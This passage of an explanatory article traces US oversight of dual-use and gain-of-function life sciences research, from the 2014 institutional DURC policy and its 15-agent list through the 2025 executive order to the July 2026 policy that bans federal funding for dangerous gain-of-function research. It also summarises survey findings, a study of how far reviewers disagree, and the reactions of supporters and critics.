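| Records of reviews and plans | Three years | Length of the grant plus three years, normally at least eight years in total |
| Statement of compliance | Every year | When applying for funding |
| Agency decision on a mitigation plan | No deadline | 60 days |
| Information about the review process | Posted publicly | Available on request |

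Neither version required institutions to publish their decisions on particular projects.

### What is known about the results

There is no public total of the projects that IREs have reviewed or found to be DURC. The best available figures come from *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. NIH officials estimated for the report that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. This estimate gives an idea of how much NIH-supported work needed at least an initial committee review, but not how much of it was DURC.

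In December 2024, agencies in the health department reported the outcomes of their DURC reviews to the president's homeland security adviser, but not to the public. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they did not publish such information because nothing required them to. They and officials at the department's preparedness agency also said that their agencies had funded no DURC. GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its reviews and the number of projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would ensure transparency in the future.

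The most detailed evidence from institutions is a survey from spring 2024. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) analyzed responses from 520 people in the United States. Asked whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy, 126 said yes, 231 said no and 50 did not know. Fifty is a lot, given that most respondents were biosafety staff. These are counts of people, and several may work at the same institution.

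Many institutions reviewed experiments that the policy did not cover. About half of the academic respondents who answered the question (93 of 180) said theirs did, compared with 27 percent of respondents at for-profit institutions and 20 percent at institutions where only one person handled biosafety and biosecurity. A participant at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) had similarly said that institutions were using the list as a starting point. The policy allowed these extra reviews but did not subject them to its federal oversight.

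No national figure for the cost of the reviews appears to be public. Gillum and colleagues asked respondents to rate financial support from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Academic respondents gave support for DURC oversight an average of 2.13, compared with 2.87 for oversight of select agents, which is required by law. They rated the policy's difficulty at 2.96 out of 5 and its effect on research at 3, the midpoint between extremely negative and extremely positive. These ratings do not suggest a heavy burden, although scientists waiting for approval might have answered differently from biosafety staff. Across all types of institution, respondents rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.80 out of 5.

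Nobody appears to have directly tested whether different IREs would reach the same decision about the same project. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) comes closest. In 2021, the researchers asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real student projects each, using questions adapted from the government's guide to the policy. On two projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. On average, two experts assessing the same project agreed on only 60 percent of the possible safety measures. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students'.

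Two of eight experts would have stopped a project on using insects to deliver protective viruses to crops. Greene and colleagues calculated that if experts in general were split the same way, about 24 percent of randomly chosen five-person committees would include nobody who wanted to stop the work. The outcome of a review could then depend on who was on the committee.

The study probably overstates the disagreement between real committees. The reviewers worked alone and could not question the scientists, while IRE members discuss each case with one another and with the PI. The projects were also borderline and involved no listed agents, so the policy would not have required a review of any of them. Still, the definition of DURC calls for the same kind of judgment whether or not an agent is listed, so some disagreement would presumably remain.

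Institutions have had some opportunities to compare their methods. NIH's *Stakeholder Engagement Workshop on Implementation of the USG Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2017) lists speakers from more than a dozen universities and hospitals, who discussed their committees, mitigation plans and training over two days in Chicago. Evans (2023) told the NSABB about an effort to learn about risk management from more than 50 organizations, including universities, funders and publishers. Many were reluctant to share their practices because they were unsure how good or original they were, even though the practices were at least as sophisticated as those of other organizations in the project. *Mitigating risks from dual use research*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that NIH check a sample of institutional reviews and publish examples of good ones. It also suggests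 letting institutions that need help request money for oversight in their grant applications.

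## Criticism of the list and its replacement, 2014 to 2026

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, reviewers first checked whether a project used one of the 15 listed agents, and only then considered what the project might do. Projects that used none of them received no further review, even if scientists expected them to produce one of the seven effects. For example, the policies required a laboratory to go through review if it was trying to make avian influenza spread more easily between mammals, but not if it was trying to do this with an unlisted respiratory virus.

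The main objection to the list is that it leaves out the mild microbes that some of the most worrying experiments would start with. The government chose the 15 agents because they were already dangerous, while the seven categories mostly describe experiments that make an agent more dangerous.

### Coronaviruses and horsepox

A longer list would not have closed every gap, because the policies' coverage also depended on who paid for the research and where it took place.

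None of the 15 agents on the list is a coronavirus. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government funded studies in Wuhan, China, in which scientists manipulated bat coronaviruses. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes those viruses as only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, but reports that concern about the studies helped lead to later rules. Because the US funded this work, the 2012 policy would have required the funding agency to screen it if the viruses had been on the list. Neither policy would have covered the same experiments if China alone had funded them, even if the viruses had been listed.

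In 2018, a team at the University of Alberta in Canada reported that it had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that has probably died out in nature, and critics feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for it as part of a vaccine project. The policies' category on extinct agents covered only listed agents, and horsepox was not listed. Listing it would probably not have brought the project under review, because a private company had funded the work at a foreign university. The omission would have mattered only if the work had taken place at an institution the policies covered, such as a US university with federal life sciences grants.

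### The defense of a short list

When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its draft of the institutional policy in 2013, it asked whether the scope should grow to include all select agents, all microbes or all life sciences research. Of the 18 comments on this question, 11 favored keeping or narrowing the scope, and seven favored widening it. But those who wanted a wider scope were generally satisfied with the existing one for the time being.

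Eight comments warned that expansion would harm research, but one institution saw no additional burden in a wider scope. It already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work and everything done at biosafety level 3, the containment level for microbes that can cause serious disease if inhaled.

OSTP also received 13 comments on more specific changes. In five, commenters were open to including weakened strains of the listed agents with enough justification. Three proposed adding genes known to make microbes more harmful or infectious, and two proposed adding studies done entirely on computers. One proposed dropping the list and reviewing any research in the seven categories, which would have brought the policy close to the NSABB's 2007 framework.

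OSTP kept the list. It reasoned that reviewing research for misuse would be new to many institutions, so they should start with a well-defined set of projects. It promised to assess the advantages and disadvantages of adding agents or categories once the policy was in operation. The list stayed the same for the next decade.

The strongest argument for the list was that it was clear, whereas the universities had found the NSABB's 2007 criterion unclear. Judging by the first federal reviews, the list also imposed little burden.

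Institutions were free to review more research than required, and many did. But an institution that found a serious risk in work on an unlisted microbe did not have to tell its funding agency or get a mitigation plan approved.

### Rules added around the list, 2014 to 2025

The government did not change the list and made separate rules for research that might start a pandemic. In October 2014, weeks after releasing the institutional policy, it paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered two coronaviruses that the DURC policies did not, but it still applied only to the viruses it named.

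OSTP's guidance of January 2017 replaced the named pathogens with a description of the research that agencies should give extra review, which was any proposal likely to create an enhanced version of a pathogen that could spread widely among people and cause serious disease. The health department adopted rules on this model in December 2017. NIH then lifted the pause and added a review step for such grants, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

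The description had its own weakness, which became obvious during the pandemic. COVID-19 kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola or smallpox does, but it devastated the world because it spreads so easily. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that a draft proposal to the NSABB would extend review to pathogens without a high fatality rate. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), the pandemic had strengthened some critics' case for overseeing more viruses. In its final recommendations of 2023, the board also wanted the DURC policies to cover any pathogen or toxin if an experiment could reasonably be expected to produce one of the seven effects, which would have abolished the list.

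In May 2024 OSTP released a single policy that was to replace the 2012 and 2014 policies and the 2017 guidance a year later. It kept a list for DURC but made it much longer, with every select agent, every pathogen in NIH's highest risk group and some from the group below. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" that officials would apply the policy without discouraging needed research.

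The people who would have to apply the policy were less happy with it. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyzed a two-day workshop held in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but found its text repetitive and its key terms unclear. They lacked federal guidance on mitigation plans and inspections, and had no new money for the extra work. One said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this." Some feared that research would move to places with less regulation. The organizers had invited participants through professional networks, and the policy was not yet in force, so these were predictions from a selected group. They still resemble the objections of 2008, which suggests that the wider scope brought back uncertainty that the short list had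 reduced.

President Trump signed an executive order on May 5, 2025, a day before the new policy was due to take effect. Gillum and colleagues describe the order as rescinding the policy, though they also report that the order required officials to revise or replace it. Agencies were to suspend funding for possible "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), NIH defined the term in June as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. The definition had no list of agents. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts had called the order's wording vague and too broad.

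NIH then searched its grants for research that met the order's definition. Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organization, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and that NIH, in a letter to the White House, had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis was not on the DURC list. As the Chinese news site Huxiu pointed out in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The suspensions are the best available evidence for defenders of a short list, because they show how much ordinary disease research officials may stop when they apply a broad definition without a list. However, the grants had been through only an internal administrative review, and an expert committee might have cleared many of them.

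### The policy of July 2026

The White House released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 28, nearly 15 months after the order. The policy is dated July 20 and describes itself as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach." It covers any biological agent, which means any toxin, microbe or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources.

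The seven categories survive almost word for word, but they have a new function. In 2014 they led to a review, after which even DURC could go ahead under an approved plan. They now form the basis of a funding ban:

| | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 listed agents | Any biological agent |
| Effects | Seven categories | The same seven, slightly reworded |
| Further test | Others could directly misapply the results, posing a significant threat with broad potential consequences | The research could have "significant negative societal consequences" |
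| If research meets the definition | It needs an approved risk mitigation plan | It cannot receive federal funding |
| Review outside the institution | By the funding agency | By one body for all agencies, which advises the funding agency |
| Purely computational research | Not covered | Not prohibited, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern |

The ban applies to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the effects, if it could also have the serious consequences. If the research only "could potentially result" in an effect, the government calls it potential dangerous gain-of-function research and may fund it after a review. Under the 2014 policy, the scientist studying how the melioidosis bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic could start work once NIH approved a plan. Under the new policy, a project designed to produce resistant bacteria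 could be ineligible for federal funding, while one in which resistance might arise by chance could still qualify.

The 2026 definition's test of harm is also broader. The definition of DURC concerned knowledge and products that someone could misapply, while the 2026 definition covers harm by any route, including an accident. Its example is an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system no longer works properly. The definition also includes "an information hazard," so deliberate misuse of results still counts.

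Two changes to the categories could matter in practice. The 2014 wording, which Georgia Tech reproduced in a campus document, covered disrupting immunity only "without clinical and/or agricultural justification." The new text drops that exception, but under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. The new text also covers all extinct agents. Huxiu gives the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus as an example of what the government will no longer fund.

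The seventh category still omits novel agents, which the government dropped from it in 2012. The only explicit addition is mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They now come under the first category.

#### Who reviews the research

Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their project meets either definition. If it might, they analyze its risks and benefits with their institutional review entity, which still has at least five members. Under the 2014 policy, this entity decided whether research was DURC, although the funding agency could disagree. Now, if an agency is considering funding the project, the case then goes to an "independent third-party review body," a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include experts in microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement,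 and it should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

The panel is closer to the "external eyes" that Paul Keim of the NSABB wanted in 2012 than anything in the DURC policies. It is independent of the scientists but not of the government, since the agencies set it up and officials can be members. It must publish an annual report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern.

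If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can both lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for failing to recognize and report such work.

#### What the policy still leaves out

The new policy covers any virus, which closes the gap that kept the Wuhan studies out of DURC review. It also bars federal funding for research in "countries of concern," which according to Huxiu include China.

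The policy would still not apply to the horsepox project, because it bans federal funding rather than the research itself. If a US university with federal grants did similar work with private money, it would have to report the work every year, but the government only "strongly" encourages such institutions to have plans for stopping it. According to a footnote, a complete ban would need new legislation.

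Purely computational research remains largely outside the ban. The policy applies to a scientist who uses software to design a new pathogen only if the proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. This is odd for rules that grew out of concern about dangerous knowledge, since other people could use a workable design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

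### Supporters, critics and the charge of vagueness

The health department, HHS, praised the policy for focusing on the consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens." Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the policy replaced weak oversight with clear and enforceable safeguards. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the department's preparedness agency, ASPR, describes the earlier policies as complex and subjective and the new one as "a single, clear standard." According to Nextgov, NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that some kinds of research are too risky to pursue.

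The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) disputed the claim of clarity, calling the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It warned that broad definitions combined with high penalties would weaken preparation for outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather see the government invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

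Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, was also uneasy. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive." Gronvall, who had been cautiously optimistic about the 2024 policy, told Reardon she thought the new one was intended to chill all kinds of infectious disease research.

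The text supports the charge of vagueness. Whether research is banned or reviewed depends on whether an effect is a "substantial risk" or "could potentially" happen, and the policy defines neither phrase. It does define "has the potential," as an outcome that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood," and the drafters presumably meant this to apply to potentially dangerous research as well. The policy also rules out using a risk mitigation plan to allow such research, yet it lets agencies fund the research after a review that requires a plan. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose research might be dangerous, while another requires one at any institution that receives federal life sciences money.

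Agency guidance could settle many of these points, but its deadline is unclear. One section of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, and another gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on November 17 if it began on the policy's date. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release, which puts the deadline at November 25.

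No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December 2026. NIH said in July that the projects it had flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until its own requirements were in place, so the tuberculosis studies among them are probably still paused. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees and start training their researchers.
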